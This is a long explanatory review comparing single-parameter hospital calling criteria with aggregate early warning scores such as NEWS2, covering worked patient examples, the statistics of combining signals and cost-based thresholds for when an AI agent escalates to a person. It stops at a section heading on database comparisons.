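# Single-parameter calling criteria and aggregate early warning scores: the evidence, and what it means for AI agent escalation rules

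## How the two kinds of trigger work

Nurses on general hospital wards measure each patient's vital signs (breathing rate, pulse, blood pressure, temperature, blood oxygen and alertness) several times a day. When the measurements become abnormal, somebody has to decide whether to carry on as before, call a ward doctor or call a team from intensive care. Many hospitals use a written rule to make this decision, and most of these rules follow one of two designs. Single-parameter criteria list extreme values, any one of which triggers a call for help. An aggregate weighted score gives each measurement points according to how abnormal it is, adds up the points and triggers a call when they reach a set total. People who build AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on someone's behalf) face a similar choice when they decide when the program should stop and consult a person.

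### Why wards need a rule

Collapse on a ward usually has a run-up. Many unexpected deaths and cardiac arrests follow a period of unstable vital signs, and Basic and Ní Chróinín (2023), in *In-hospital outcomes among older medical inpatients admitted to aged care wards*, give this as the original reason for sending emergency teams to patients whose hearts are still beating. In the older system the staff often had the warning in writing and could do little with it. The review *Rapid response systems* describes nurses who noticed that a patient was "going off" but had neither the training nor the authority to act. They relied on junior doctors who had themselves learned little about resuscitation, and a problem could take hours or even days to climb from one level of seniority to the next. At Liverpool Hospital in Sydney, 71% of cardiac arrests on the general wards in 1989 ended in death, according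 to Daffurn, Lee and colleagues (1994), in *Do nurses know when to summon emergency assistance?*

A written trigger addresses nurses' lack of authority as much as the medical problem. A nurse who can point to a number doesn't have to win an argument with a registrar to get help. *The United Kingdom's National Early Warning Score* (Holland and Kellett, 2023) lists among the score's benefits that nurses find it easier to ask senior doctors for help and that there is less conflict over referrals.

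The trigger is hard to set. If it is too sensitive, staff stop taking alerts seriously and the response team gets more calls than it can handle. If it is not sensitive enough, the team isn't called to patients who need it. The committee behind the British score worried about both problems. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) records that the committee had to decide whether an alert should depend on an extreme change in one measurement, a total across all of them, or some combination.

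### One extreme value is enough

Liverpool Hospital chose the first option. Its medical emergency team (MET) brings intensive-care skills to any ward patient who meets the calling criteria. *Rapid response systems* dates the team to 1989, while Basic and Ní Chróinín date it to 1990. Today it consists of an intensive care registrar, a medical registrar and an intensive care nurse, and it reaches the bedside within minutes. Staff can call the team without going through the hierarchy. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital where any clinical employee, including physiotherapists and social workers, could ring the team directly. The criteria hung on a large red poster in every ward.

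Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components of Medical Emergency Team Criteria*, print a typical list. Staff call the team for any one of these:

- a threatened airway, or any respiratory or cardiac arrest
- breathing rate under 5 or over 30 a minute
- pulse under 40 or over 140 a minute
- systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two figures) under 90 mmHg
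- a sudden fall in consciousness, such as more than 2 points on the Glasgow Coma Scale, the standard bedside measure
- repeated or prolonged seizures
- serious worry about a patient who fits none of the above

Hospitals agree on the form of the list much more than on its contents. Smith and colleagues collected 44 versions, in which the upper limit for pulse ranges from 100 to 140 and the lower limit for systolic pressure from 80 to 100. Most versions also include low oxygen saturation (the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen), usually with a limit of 90%. A result for "MET criteria" is therefore a result for the particular list used.

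New South Wales has built the same idea into a two-step system called Between the Flags. The name comes from the beach: NSW Health's *Between the Flags*, a leaflet for patients and families, compares ward staff to the surf lifesavers who keep watch over swimmers. The Clinical Excellence Commission, the agency that led the programme, introduced it in 2010 and reports that 225 public facilities use it, with more than 84,000 emergency calls a year. The observation chart has coloured bands. A value in the yellow zone may lead to a Clinical Review within 30 minutes, which at Liverpool usually means one junior doctor. A value in the red zone requires an immediate Rapid Response call, the equivalent of calling the MET. Basic and Ní Chróinín give the main thresholds:

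| Sign | Yellow zone | Red zone |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 5–10 or 25–30 | under 5 or over 30 |
| Oxygen saturation | 90–95% | under 90% |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 90–100 or 180–200 | under 90 or over 200 |
| Heart rate (per minute) | 40–50 or 120–140 | under 40 or over 140 |
| Temperature (°C) | under 35.5 or over 38.5 | no limit |
| Consciousness | reduced, or new confusion | sudden marked fall, or response to pain only |

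Staff have no discretion in the red zone but a good deal in the yellow zone. Under NSW Health's *Recognition and management of patients who are deteriorating* (2025), a nurse who records a yellow value consults the nurse in charge, and together they decide whether to call. They consider what is usual for this patient, which way the trend is going, and whether there is more than one yellow observation. So even in this single-parameter system, nurses combine observations, though they do it by judgement, without fixed weights or a fixed total. If a patient has not improved within an hour of a Clinical Review, the case becomes red. The current policy also has a blue zone on some charts, where staff watch the patient more closely and consider an early review.

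### Adding up the points

The other tradition began in Britain in 1997, when Morgan and colleagues proposed the first aggregate weighted score. Holland and Kellett trace it to APACHE II, an intensive care scoring system. The reasoning was that the risk of death rises with the number of abnormal signs, so a single total should track how ill a patient is better than checking each sign separately. Morgan's group meant the total to get skilled help to the bedside in time, not to serve as a forecast.

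Hospitals adopted the idea and then modified it. By the late 2000s, scores and their weights differed between hospitals, and sometimes between wards, so the same patient might be rated low-risk on one chart and high-risk on another. Prytherch and colleagues derived a score called ViEWS from 198,755 sets of observations on 35,585 acute medical patients. It outperformed 33 existing scores at predicting death in hospital within 24 hours. The Royal College of Physicians made small changes to ViEWS based on clinical opinion and published the result in 2012 as the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS. Its main argument for the new score was standardisation, and the committee did not let debate over exact weights and thresholds delay that. The weights are best read as a sensible compromise that every hospital could share.

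The 2017 revision, NEWS2, kept the core of the score but changed the points in two ways. New confusion now scores 3, and a second oxygen scale covers people with a form of chronic respiratory failure whose target saturation is only 88–92%. The full table below is from the Royal College of Physicians' chart *The NEWS scoring system* (2017). Points rise in both directions from the zero column.

| Measurement | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
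|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate (per minute) | ≤8 | – | 9–11 | 12–20 | – | 21–24 | ≥25 |
| Oxygen saturation, scale 1 (%) | ≤91 | 92–93 | 94–95 | ≥96 | – | – | – |
| Oxygen saturation, scale 2 (%) | ≤83 | 84–85 | 86–87 | 88–92, or ≥93 on air | 93–94 on oxygen | 95–96 on oxygen | ≥97 on oxygen |
| Air or oxygen? | – | oxygen | – | air | – | – | – |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | ≤90 | 91–100 | 101–110 | 111–219 | – | – | ≥220 |
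| Pulse (per minute) | ≤40 | – | 41–50 | 51–90 | 91–110 | 111–130 | ≥131 |
| Consciousness | – | – | – | alert | – | – | new confusion, or responds only to voice, only to pain, or not at all |
| Temperature (°C) | ≤35.0 | – | above 35.0, up to 36.0 | above 36.0, up to 38.0 | above 38.0, up to 39.0 | above 39.0 | – |

Staff use one oxygen scale or the other, so seven items count towards the total and the maximum is 20. No single sign can contribute more than 3. It takes at least two abnormal items to reach a total of 5, and at least three to reach 7. Those two totals are where the response changes:

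| Total | Observations at least | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | every 12 hours | routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | every 4–6 hours | a registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 5–6 | every hour | urgent review, usually by a ward doctor or acute team nurse, who decides whether to involve critical care |
| 7 or more | continuous | emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills |

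This ladder has a weaker basis than the points do. Holland and Kellett describe it as expert opinion that took no account of workload, and they question the assumption that mild abnormalities need less skill to sort out than severe ones. Still, a hospital can raise the trigger by a point if its team is stretched, or lower it if the team has spare capacity. With a plain MET list, staff either call or they don't, and changing the workload means rewriting the thresholds.

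Some hospitals use both designs together. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, in its summary of a 2007 review by Gao and colleagues, calls these combination systems. One example is the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *ADDS chart without blood pressure table* (2012). On that chart, a total of 6 or 7 brings a senior doctor within 30 minutes, and either a total of 8 or any single observation in the purple area triggers an emergency call. NEWS2 also combines the two to a lesser extent, since a score of 3 on any one sign prompts an urgent ward review whatever the total.

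### Two patients, scored both ways

Two hypothetical patients show how much the results of the two designs can differ. Patient A has slightly abnormal readings for almost every vital sign. Patient B's only abnormal reading is low blood pressure.

| Measurement | Patient A | NEWS2 points | Patient B | NEWS2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 | 2 | normal | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 | normal | 0 |
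| Air or oxygen? | air | 0 | air | 0 |
| Systolic pressure | 105 | 1 | 85 | 3 |
| Pulse | 105 | 1 | normal | 0 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 | alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.3 °C | 1 | normal | 0 |
| **NEWS2 total** | | **6** | | **3** |
| **Typical MET list** | no criterion met | | call the team | |
| **Between the Flags** | one yellow value | | red zone | |

On the typical MET list, worry is the only reason to call about patient A. Between the Flags does slightly better because a saturation of 94% is a yellow value, but the nurse in charge may reasonably decide that one yellow value does not justify a review. Under NEWS2, the patient gets hourly observations and an urgent assessment by someone who can bring in critical care. If the saturation falls another percentage point, the total score reaches 7 and the critical care team comes.

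For patient B the order reverses, and the MET is at the bedside within minutes. The NEWS2 total is 3, in the lowest band above zero, and a doctor comes because of a separate rule for any single parameter that scores 3. The total would still be 3 if the pressure fell from 85 to 60. In the aged care wards that Basic and Ní Chróinín studied, low blood pressure was the most common reason for a MET call, accounting for 103 of 433.

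The gap can be much wider. Take an alert patient breathing 30 times a minute, with a pulse of 140, a systolic pressure of 90, a saturation of 94% on air and a temperature of 39.5 °C. Every value is just within the limits on a typical MET list, so no numerical criterion would trigger a call, yet the NEWS2 total is 12. Any competent nurse would still call for help, but the trigger would be the nurse's worry.

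Some of the disagreement, though, comes from the thresholds rather than the design. Among the 44 lists that Smith and colleagues gathered, one has limits of 100 for pulse and 38.0 °C for temperature, and would catch patient A on both. Two others trigger only when systolic pressure is below 80, and would miss patient B. Widening the limits catches more patients like A, but also everyone whose pulse is 105 because they are in pain or have just walked back from the bathroom. The two cases also don't show which patient is in more danger. Judging that would require outcome data from large numbers of similar patients.

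### Worry overrides the numbers

In both traditions, worried staff can call for help whatever the chart shows. Serious worry is on the MET list. It is also a red-zone criterion in New South Wales, where NSW Health's *Standard Adult General Observation Chart* includes worry expressed by patients and their families. The Royal College of Physicians recommends that concern about a patient "should always override the NEWS" when the professional at the bedside thinks escalation is necessary.

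Worry can trigger a call when the numbers do not, but a nurse who isn't worried about a patient with a red-zone value must still call. Relaxing a trigger requires a more formal process. In New South Wales, a doctor can alter the calling criteria for a particular patient, such as someone whose blood pressure is always low, but the attending specialist must confirm the change. Changes for short-term conditions lapse after 12 hours at most.

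Staff worry about a patient may account for a large share of calls in practice. Smith and colleagues left it out of their comparison because staff use it alongside both designs, and they tested only the physiological part of each rule. They also left out threatened airways and seizures, which accounted for 2% and 0.6% of MET calls in one ten-year record. This is a fair way to compare the physiological parts, but it means that the rules in most statistical studies include fewer criteria than the rules used on wards.

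### How researchers measure a rule

To test these rules, researchers usually take a large set of past observations, mark those that came shortly before a bad outcome, and check when each rule would have fired. The bad outcome is usually death, cardiac arrest or unplanned admission to intensive care within 24 hours. The counts below are invented, but the proportion of observations followed by a bad outcome is realistic. In Smith and colleagues' data from a hospital in Portsmouth, 20,705 of 2,245,778 sets of observations (0.9%) came before a bad outcome.

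| | Bad outcome within 24 hours | No bad outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fires | 50 | 495 | 545 |
| Rule stays silent | 50 | 9,405 | 9,455 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

**Sensitivity** is how often the rule fires when a bad outcome follows, here on 50 of 100 observations, or 50%. **Specificity** is how often the rule does not fire when no bad outcome follows, here on 9,405 of 9,900 observations, or 95%. **Positive predictive value** is the share of triggers followed by a bad outcome, here 50 of 545, or about 9%. **Trigger rate**, a measure of workload, is the share of all observations on which the rule fires, here 545 of 10,000, or about 5.5%.

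A specificity of 95% sounds excellent, and yet ten out of eleven calls in this example are false alarms. The reason is that bad outcomes are rare. If *p* is the proportion of observations that precede one, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 1%, this gives the 9% above. On a ward with much sicker patients, where *p* is 10%, the same rule has a predictive value of 53%. This dependence on *p* makes predictive values from different hospitals hard to compare, and it means that a small loss of specificity on an ordinary ward can produce many extra calls.

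All four figures describe a rule at one setting, but a score can be set to trigger at many different totals. Lowering the trigger from 7 to 5 raises both sensitivity and the number of false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) for every possible total gives a curve, and the area under it is the **AUROC**. This is the probability that a randomly chosen observation that preceded a bad outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

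A MET list has only one setting, so it produces a single point on the plot rather than a curve. Smith and colleagues drew the NEWS curve and marked each of the 44 lists on the same axes. A point below the curve means that some NEWS threshold (or a mix of two neighbouring ones) would catch as many bad outcomes with fewer false alarms. They drew a second plot with trigger rate in place of the false-alarm rate. It shows how many calls it takes to catch a given share of the patients who deteriorate, which is closer to what a hospital manager wants to know.

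The meaning of all such figures depends on what the researchers counted. Smith and colleagues counted sets of observations, so a patient who stayed three weeks had more weight than one who stayed a night, although their results hardly changed when they drew one random set from each stay. The review by Gao and colleagues counted patients, and sensitivity per patient is a different quantity from sensitivity per observation.

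The second problem is more awkward, because the patients in these records were receiving treatment. If a high score brings a doctor who prevents a cardiac arrest, the record shows a trigger with no bad outcome after it, so the success counts as a false alarm. If help comes too late or does nothing, the same score appears to have predicted well. Holland and Kellett compare NEWS to a fire alarm, which is valuable for the fires it helps to prevent or put out, not for the number of burnt buildings it correctly predicted.

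## What probability theory says about "any one" rules and sums

Probability theory explains why single-parameter lists need such extreme limits and when adding up points is the best possible way to use the same readings, but it isn't enough on its own to determine whether patient A or patient B is in more danger.

### How false alarms pile up

A single-parameter list is a logical OR. It fires if the breathing rate is out of range, or the pulse is, or the blood pressure is, and so on down the list. Let *f*ᵢ be the false-alarm rate of sign *i* (1 minus its specificity). The list stays silent only if every sign stays within its limits. If the signs vary independently in patients who are not deteriorating, the chance of that is the product of all the (1 − *f*ᵢ), and so

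false-alarm rate of the list = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₙ).

If each of six signs has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the whole list has a rate of about 5.9%. Keeping the list's rate at 1% requires a rate of only about 0.17% for each sign.

Assuming the signs are independent is pessimistic here. A patient in pain may have both a fast pulse and fast breathing, and two false alarms on the same observation make only one call. However the signs are correlated, the list's false-alarm rate can't be lower than the highest rate for any single sign or higher than the sum of the rates for all the signs. For six signs with a 1% rate each, the list's rate is between 1% and 6%.

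Each new criterion adds false alarms but also raises the list's sensitivity, because it is another chance to catch a patient. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (2024) gives formulas for this trade-off when the tests are independent. The table applies them to three tests, each with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, where 1% of people have the condition.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
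|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 90% | 90% | 8% |
| Any one of three positive | 99.9% | 72.9% | 4% |
| At least two of three positive | 97.2% | 97.2% | 26% |
| All three positive | 72.9% | 99.9% | 88% |

"At least two of three" is a simple aggregate score, with one point per test and a trigger at 2. It has higher sensitivity and specificity than a single test. The "any one" rule catches nearly every case but has the lowest predictive value in the table. The same paper finds that OR rules do best when the condition is common, because missed cases are then the main source of error. On a general ward, where around 1% of observations precede a bad outcome, false alarms are the bigger problem.

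The designer of a list can keep false alarms down by moving every limit further from normal. If each sign follows a bell curve in stable patients and only high readings count, a false-alarm rate of 1% for a sign puts its limit about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and a rate of 0.17% puts it at about 2.9. The higher limits miss more patients like A, who have several mildly abnormal signs. The next table compares rules that each have a false-alarm rate of 1%, using two deteriorating patients. One has all six signs running one standard deviation high, and the other has one sign running four standard deviations high and the other five normal.

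| Deteriorating patient | Chance that "any one" fires | Chance that an equal-weight sum fires |
|---|---|---|
| Six signs, each mildly raised | 15% | 55% |
| One sign, greatly raised | 86% | 24% |

So each rule is good at finding one kind of patient and poor at finding the other. The same contrast appears when statisticians combine p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Using only the smallest p-value is an "any one" rule, while Fisher's method, from the 1930s, adds up the logarithms of all the p-values. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2018) explain in *TFisher Tests* that the smallest p-value works best when very few of the tests carry a real signal, and Fisher's sum works best when they all do. Weak signals can be detectable as a group even when none stands out individually.

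Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, are more critical of the smallest-value rule. They note that any sensible method is optimal against some alternative, but that the alternative that makes this rule exactly optimal is contrived, and they find the rule "very difficult to justify in practice". Their criticism concerns exact optimality, while the result Zhang and colleagues cite concerns large collections of tests. Neither applies neatly to six vital signs. Zhang and colleagues' own method may be more useful here. It ignores p-values above a cutoff and gives the rest more weight the further they fall below it, and it works best over a wide range of patterns between the two extremes. Early warning scores are similar in that they give no points for readings in the normal range and more points the further a reading falls outside it.

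### What the points stand for

Adding up points is the best possible rule under one condition. The explanation starts with the likelihood ratio of a finding, which is how many times more common the finding is before a bad outcome than otherwise. If a breathing rate in the low twenties appears in 25% of observations that precede a bad outcome and 10% of those that don't, its likelihood ratio is 2.5.

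Likelihood ratios act on odds. A risk of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and each new finding multiplies the odds by its ratio, provided that the findings are independent given the outcome. This means that among patients who will deteriorate, knowing one sign gives no information about the others, and the same holds among patients who won't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(new odds) = log(starting odds) + log(LR₁) + log(LR₂) + … + log(LRₙ).

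The points in an ideal score would be these logarithms, rescaled and rounded, and a threshold on the total would be a threshold on the patient's risk. With a starting risk of 1%, and invented but plausible ratios, two patients like A and B come out as follows:

| Findings | New odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three mild signs, ratio 2.5 each | 1/99 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 0.158 | 13.6% |
| One extreme sign, ratio 10 | 1/99 × 10 = 0.101 | 9.2% |

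If one point stands for a factor of 2.5, the three mild signs add up to 3 points and the extreme sign is worth about 2.5. Each mild sign alone would cause little worry, since it raises the risk only to about 2.5%. An extreme sign with a ratio above 15.6 would outweigh the three mild signs combined.

Engineers use the same rule for networks of sensors that each report yes or no to a central computer. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) shows that the best way to combine such reports, when they are independent given the truth, is a weighted sum with larger weights for more reliable sensors. A yes adds the logarithm of the ratio of the sensor's hit rate to its false-alarm rate. If a sensor catches 60% of events with a 10% false-alarm rate, a yes multiplies the odds of an event by 6. If its false-alarm rate were 1%, a yes would multiply them by 60. *Decision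 Fusion in Wireless Networks*, a 2026 survey by Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, covers this rule, which Chair and Varshney published in 1986, alongside simpler ones such as OR, AND and "at least *k* out of *n*". *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) applies the rule to heart rate and respiration signals to detect sepsis in newborn babies.

A "no" from a decent sensor also changes the odds, and is mildly reassuring. For the first of those two sensors, it multiplies the odds by about 0.44. NEWS gives a normal reading zero points, although one might expect a negative number. This works as long as the starting risk is that of a patient whose readings are all normal, and the points for an abnormal reading are counted relative to a normal one.

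The claim that nothing can beat this ranking rests on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on choosing between two hypotheses. In *Combining several screening tests*, McIntosh and Pepe (2002) used it to show that ranking people by their probability of disease, given all their markers together, gives the highest possible sensitivity at every false-alarm rate, and therefore the highest possible AUROC. In *Robust Combination Testing*, Jain, Jónasson and colleagues (2023) reached the same ranking by a different route, without assuming anything about how the tests are correlated. Ranking by true risk is therefore best whether or not the signs are independent. Independence matters only when that risk is calculated by adding one number per sign.

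Jain and colleagues compared their optimal combinations of rapid COVID-19 tests with the usual crude rules ("any", "all" and "majority"). When specificity had to be at least 95%, the optimal combinations increased sensitivity by a relative 8% for antibody tests and 2% for antigen tests. These gains are useful but modest, and they come from a handful of tests for a single condition.

### When the signs overlap

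Vital signs are not independent. Newman and Kohn (2018), in *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, a textbook chapter on diagnosis, consider departures from independence "probably the rule rather than the exception". An earlier edition of the chapter gives the example of pneumonia in a nursing home. Suppose blue-tinged skin has a likelihood ratio of 5 and low oxygen saturation a ratio of 6. Multiplying them to get 30 would overstate the odds of pneumonia in a patient with both, because skin colour and saturation are two ways of observing the same lack of oxygen.

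Overlap can also arise when signs measure different things. Severe cases tend to be abnormal on every test and mild cases on few, so the results agree more often than they would if the tests were independent. The same happens among patients without the disease. Someone with stomach pain but no appendicitis may have another infection that raises both the temperature and the white cell count.

In the worked example, suppose the second and third mild signs largely repeat the first, so each contributes a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. The odds become 1/99 × 2.5 × 1.3 × 1.3, or 0.043, and the risk is 4.1% instead of 13.6%. The patient with one extreme sign, at 9.2%, now has more than twice the risk. A score that gave each mild sign a full point would still total 3, although the evidence would be worth only about 1.6 points. NEWS can double count in this way because three of its seven items (breathing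 rate, oxygen saturation and use of oxygen) concern the lungs.

Newman and Kohn's main example uses data from 5,556 pregnancies screened for Down syndrome. One ultrasound sign, a thick layer of fluid at the back of the neck, had a likelihood ratio of 7.0, and another, an absent nasal bone, had a ratio of 27.8. Multiplying the ratios gives about 194, which would raise a starting risk of 6% to 92.5%. Because the two signs provide overlapping evidence, the actual ratio for fetuses with both was 68.8, almost two-thirds lower, and the actual risk was 81%.

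The usual fix is to estimate all the weights together, as logistic regression does. It fits the log odds of the outcome to a weighted sum of the findings, so each weight reflects what that finding adds to the others. In the Down syndrome data, the odds ratio for the neck measurement fell from 17.4 when it was the only predictor to 8.7 when the model also included the nasal bone. The odds ratio for the nasal bone fell from 87 to 53. The fitted sum put the risk for fetuses with both signs at 85%, close to the true 81%. Overlap is therefore more a reason to avoid estimating weights one sign at a time than a reason to avoid sums. It does give the "any one" rule a modest advantage, because that rule doesn't add findings together and so can't count the same evidence twice.

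### What a good reading can make up for

A sum is a compensatory rule, in which a good value on one measure can make up for a bad value on another. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares two graduate school applicants, one with an admissions test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the other with 680 and 3.7. Most people would let the better grades partly offset the lower test score, but it is hard to decide by how much. A single-parameter list is non-compensatory, so a systolic pressure of 85 triggers a call even if the patient's temperature is perfect.

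In NEWS, normal readings compensate for an extreme one by adding nothing towards the threshold, rather than by lowering the total. An urgent review requires a total of 5 points, and a single vital sign can contribute at most 3, so one abnormal sign cannot trigger a review through the total, however extreme it is. Supplemental oxygen adds 2 points, which would bring a patient with a 3-point reading exactly to the threshold.

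The cap causes this blind spot, not the adding. Log-likelihood ratios have no upper limit. A finding that never occurs without the disease has an infinite ratio, and as Newman and Kohn note, it should settle the diagnosis whatever the other tests show. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues found in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important* that risk roughly doubled with each extra point between totals of 3 and 5. At that rate, the 3 points given for a systolic pressure of 60 represent only an eightfold rise in risk. If such a pressure raised the risk a hundredfold, it would deserve between 6 and 7 points and would trigger an urgent review by itself. An uncapped score would behave much like a combination system, in which moderate abnormalities add up and a single extreme value can trigger a review.

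There are still reasons to cap how much one measurement can add to the score. Very extreme readings are rare, so any estimate of their likelihood ratio rests on few patients, and some of those readings are errors from a loose probe or a badly fitting cuff. A cap limits the effect of one faulty reading on the total, but the hospital then needs a separate rule for patients whose single extreme reading is real.

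### When one sign should be enough

An "any one" rule is the right choice when a single factor is enough to cause the harm. A blocked airway will kill a patient whose pulse and temperature are normal, so averaging it with other readings would make no sense. More generally, the rule is correct when each item on the list, even with everything else normal, puts the patient's risk above the level at which someone should act.

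Whether that is so depends on the level chosen. The Down syndrome data give four levels of risk:

| Neck measurement | Nasal bone | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| normal | present | 1% |
| raised | present | 11% |
| normal | absent | 43% |
| raised | absent | 81% |

Further testing at this stage is invasive and can end the pregnancy. A doctor who would offer it at a risk of 5% should do so if either sign is abnormal, which is an OR rule. If the cutoff is 15%, the doctor should offer it whenever the nasal bone is abnormal, regardless of the neck measurement. If the cutoff is 50%, both signs must be abnormal, which is an AND rule. The evidence and the ranking are the same in all three cases, and only the cutoff changes. When there are few findings, a risk score reduces to an OR rule if the cutoff is very low and an AND rule if it is very high.

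When a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, the cutoff is low, and OR rules are common in that kind of medicine. Under the Ottawa Ankle Rule, any one of several findings is enough to justify an X-ray. Newman and Kohn also describe a study of 3,066 feverish babies aged three months or less, of whom 63 had bacteria in the blood or bacterial meningitis. The researchers used a computer to search for the best sequence of questions, counting a missed case as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The result was an "any one" rule that classed a baby as high-risk if it looked moderately or very ill, was under 25 days old, or had a temperature of at least 38.6 °C. This rule catches 59 of the 63 cases, but it labels 2,010 of the babies, about two-thirds, as high-risk. That may be acceptable in a clinic where the alternative is a missed case of meningitis, but a ward's emergency team could not keep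 up with calls on two-thirds of the ward's observations.

Missing measurements are another reason to prefer an OR rule. It can trigger a call from whatever readings exist, so a blood pressure of 85 is enough even if nobody has taken the temperature. A score needs all its items, and counting a missing one as zero treats it as normal. A normal reading should lower the odds, but a reading that is missing for no particular reason should leave them unchanged, so treating the two alike makes the patient look safer than the evidence supports. Studies of scores tend to avoid the issue. Jarvis and colleagues, for example, excluded incomplete sets of observations. A partial NEWS total is still of some use as a minimum, because no item scores negative points. If the measured items add up to 5, the missing ones can't lower the total.

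### How exact the weights need to be

Dawes argued that a score can work without precisely estimated weights, so a designer who lacks thousands of past cases need not fall back on a list. In Dawes's terms, a proper linear model has weights chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible. An improper one has weights that are chosen by intuition, set equal, or drawn at random with only the direction of each fixed in advance. Dawes compared these models with expert judgement in several sets of data. The figures are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how well regression weights predicted cases that were not used to fit them.

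| What was predicted | Experts or other judges | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges every time, and better than regression weights in three cases out of four. Regression did better only in the study of 861 psychiatric patients. Dawes's rule of thumb was that regression needs 15 or 20 observations for each predictor before its weights do better than equal ones on new cases. The best-known example in the paper, which Harford retells in *The surprising power of simple predictions* (2026), predicts whether a couple is happy from how often they make love minus how often they fight. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love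 more often than they fought, and all 12 unhappy couples fought more often than they made love.

Equal weights do so well because moderate changes to the best weights barely alter the ranking, a property Dawes calls a flat maximum. If *X* and *Y* are unrelated measures on the same scale, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still correlate at 0.80. People are good at the hard part, which is knowing which variables to include and which direction is bad, but they are much worse at combining the variables in their heads.

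The argument requires the variables to be on a common scale. Dawes insists on this because adding raw test scores to raw grade averages would be nonsense. A higher value of each variable must also point toward the same outcome, whatever the values of the others. Raw vital signs don't meet this second condition, because a pulse can be too slow as well as too fast. An early warning score handles this by giving points for both.

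A more serious limit of equal weights is that they underweight a decisive sign. If one of six unrelated signs carried all the information, the equal-weight sum would have a correlation of only 0.41 with the ideal score. Equal weights are a good default when each sign matters somewhat, but a poor one when the signs include a blocked airway. Dawes was also mostly concerned with choosing the best candidates from a pool, which requires only a ranking, whereas a nurse deciding whether to call about a single patient needs a cutoff.

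### Setting the threshold from costs

The cutoff should depend on what the two possible mistakes cost. Suppose that calling for review always costs *c*, and that carrying on without review costs *w* if things go wrong and nothing otherwise. If the chance of things going wrong is *q*, carrying on has an expected cost of *q* × *w*. Review is the cheaper option when *q* × *w* is greater than *c*, or in other words when

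*q* > *c* / *w*.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove this for an AI model that must either act on its own decision or escalate it to a person. They use the model's chance of being correct, so it should escalate when that chance is below 1 − *c*/*w*. If a mistake is weighted four times as heavily as a review, the model should escalate whenever it is less than 75% sure.

For the hypothetical patients, if a mistake is ten times as bad as a review, the threshold is 10%. The patient with three independent mild signs (13.6%) gets a review, but the one with a single extreme sign (9.2%) falls just short. If a mistake is twenty times as bad, the threshold is 5% and both get a review. The patient whose mild signs overlap (4.1%) gets one only when the ratio reaches about 25. Above a ratio of 100, the threshold is below the starting risk of 1%, so patients get a review whatever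 their score.

Doctors have a version of the same formula for treatment, which Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. Under this formula, doctors should treat when the probability of disease is at least *l* / (*l* + *b*), where *l* is the loss from treating a healthy person and *b* is the net benefit of treating a sick one. If the decision is whether to review rather than treat, *l* is *c* and *b* is *w* − *c*, so the threshold is again *c*/*w*. Böttcher and Felder also compared ways of combining tests for prostate cancer, colorectal cancer and coronary artery disease. For each disease, the best choice among "any", "all", "majority" and a single test depended on the costs and on how likely the disease was before testing.

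The formula needs a calibrated probability. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in the estimate, in either direction, raises the expected cost. Both faults described earlier produce errors of this kind. A score that ignores overlap estimates a 4.1% risk as 13.6%, so a 10% threshold triggers a review that the true risk doesn't justify. A capped score underestimates the risk to a patient whose single extreme reading is real.

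It also assumes that review always prevents the harm. If review prevents it only half the time, the benefit of asking halves and the threshold doubles. *c* also rises as calls become more frequent, because an emergency team that is busy with one patient is unavailable to the next. Any fixed threshold, such as the NEWS totals of 5 and 7, implies some ratio of *c* to the harm that review would prevent, which a hospital can work out by measuring the risk at each total.

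## Large database comparisons of the two designs

A score should perform better than a list if most patients who deteriorate on a ward resemble patient A, and worse if most resemble patient B. The most detailed evidence comes from Portsmouth, where Smith and colleagues applied NEWS and 44 single-parameter lists to the same 2,245,778 sets of observations. NEWS did better than every list. A comparison at five American hospitals found no such advantage when the rules had equal specificity. The two results conflict less than they appear to, but the difference in performance between the designs is probably smaller than the Portsmouth figures suggest.

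### Forty-four lists and one score

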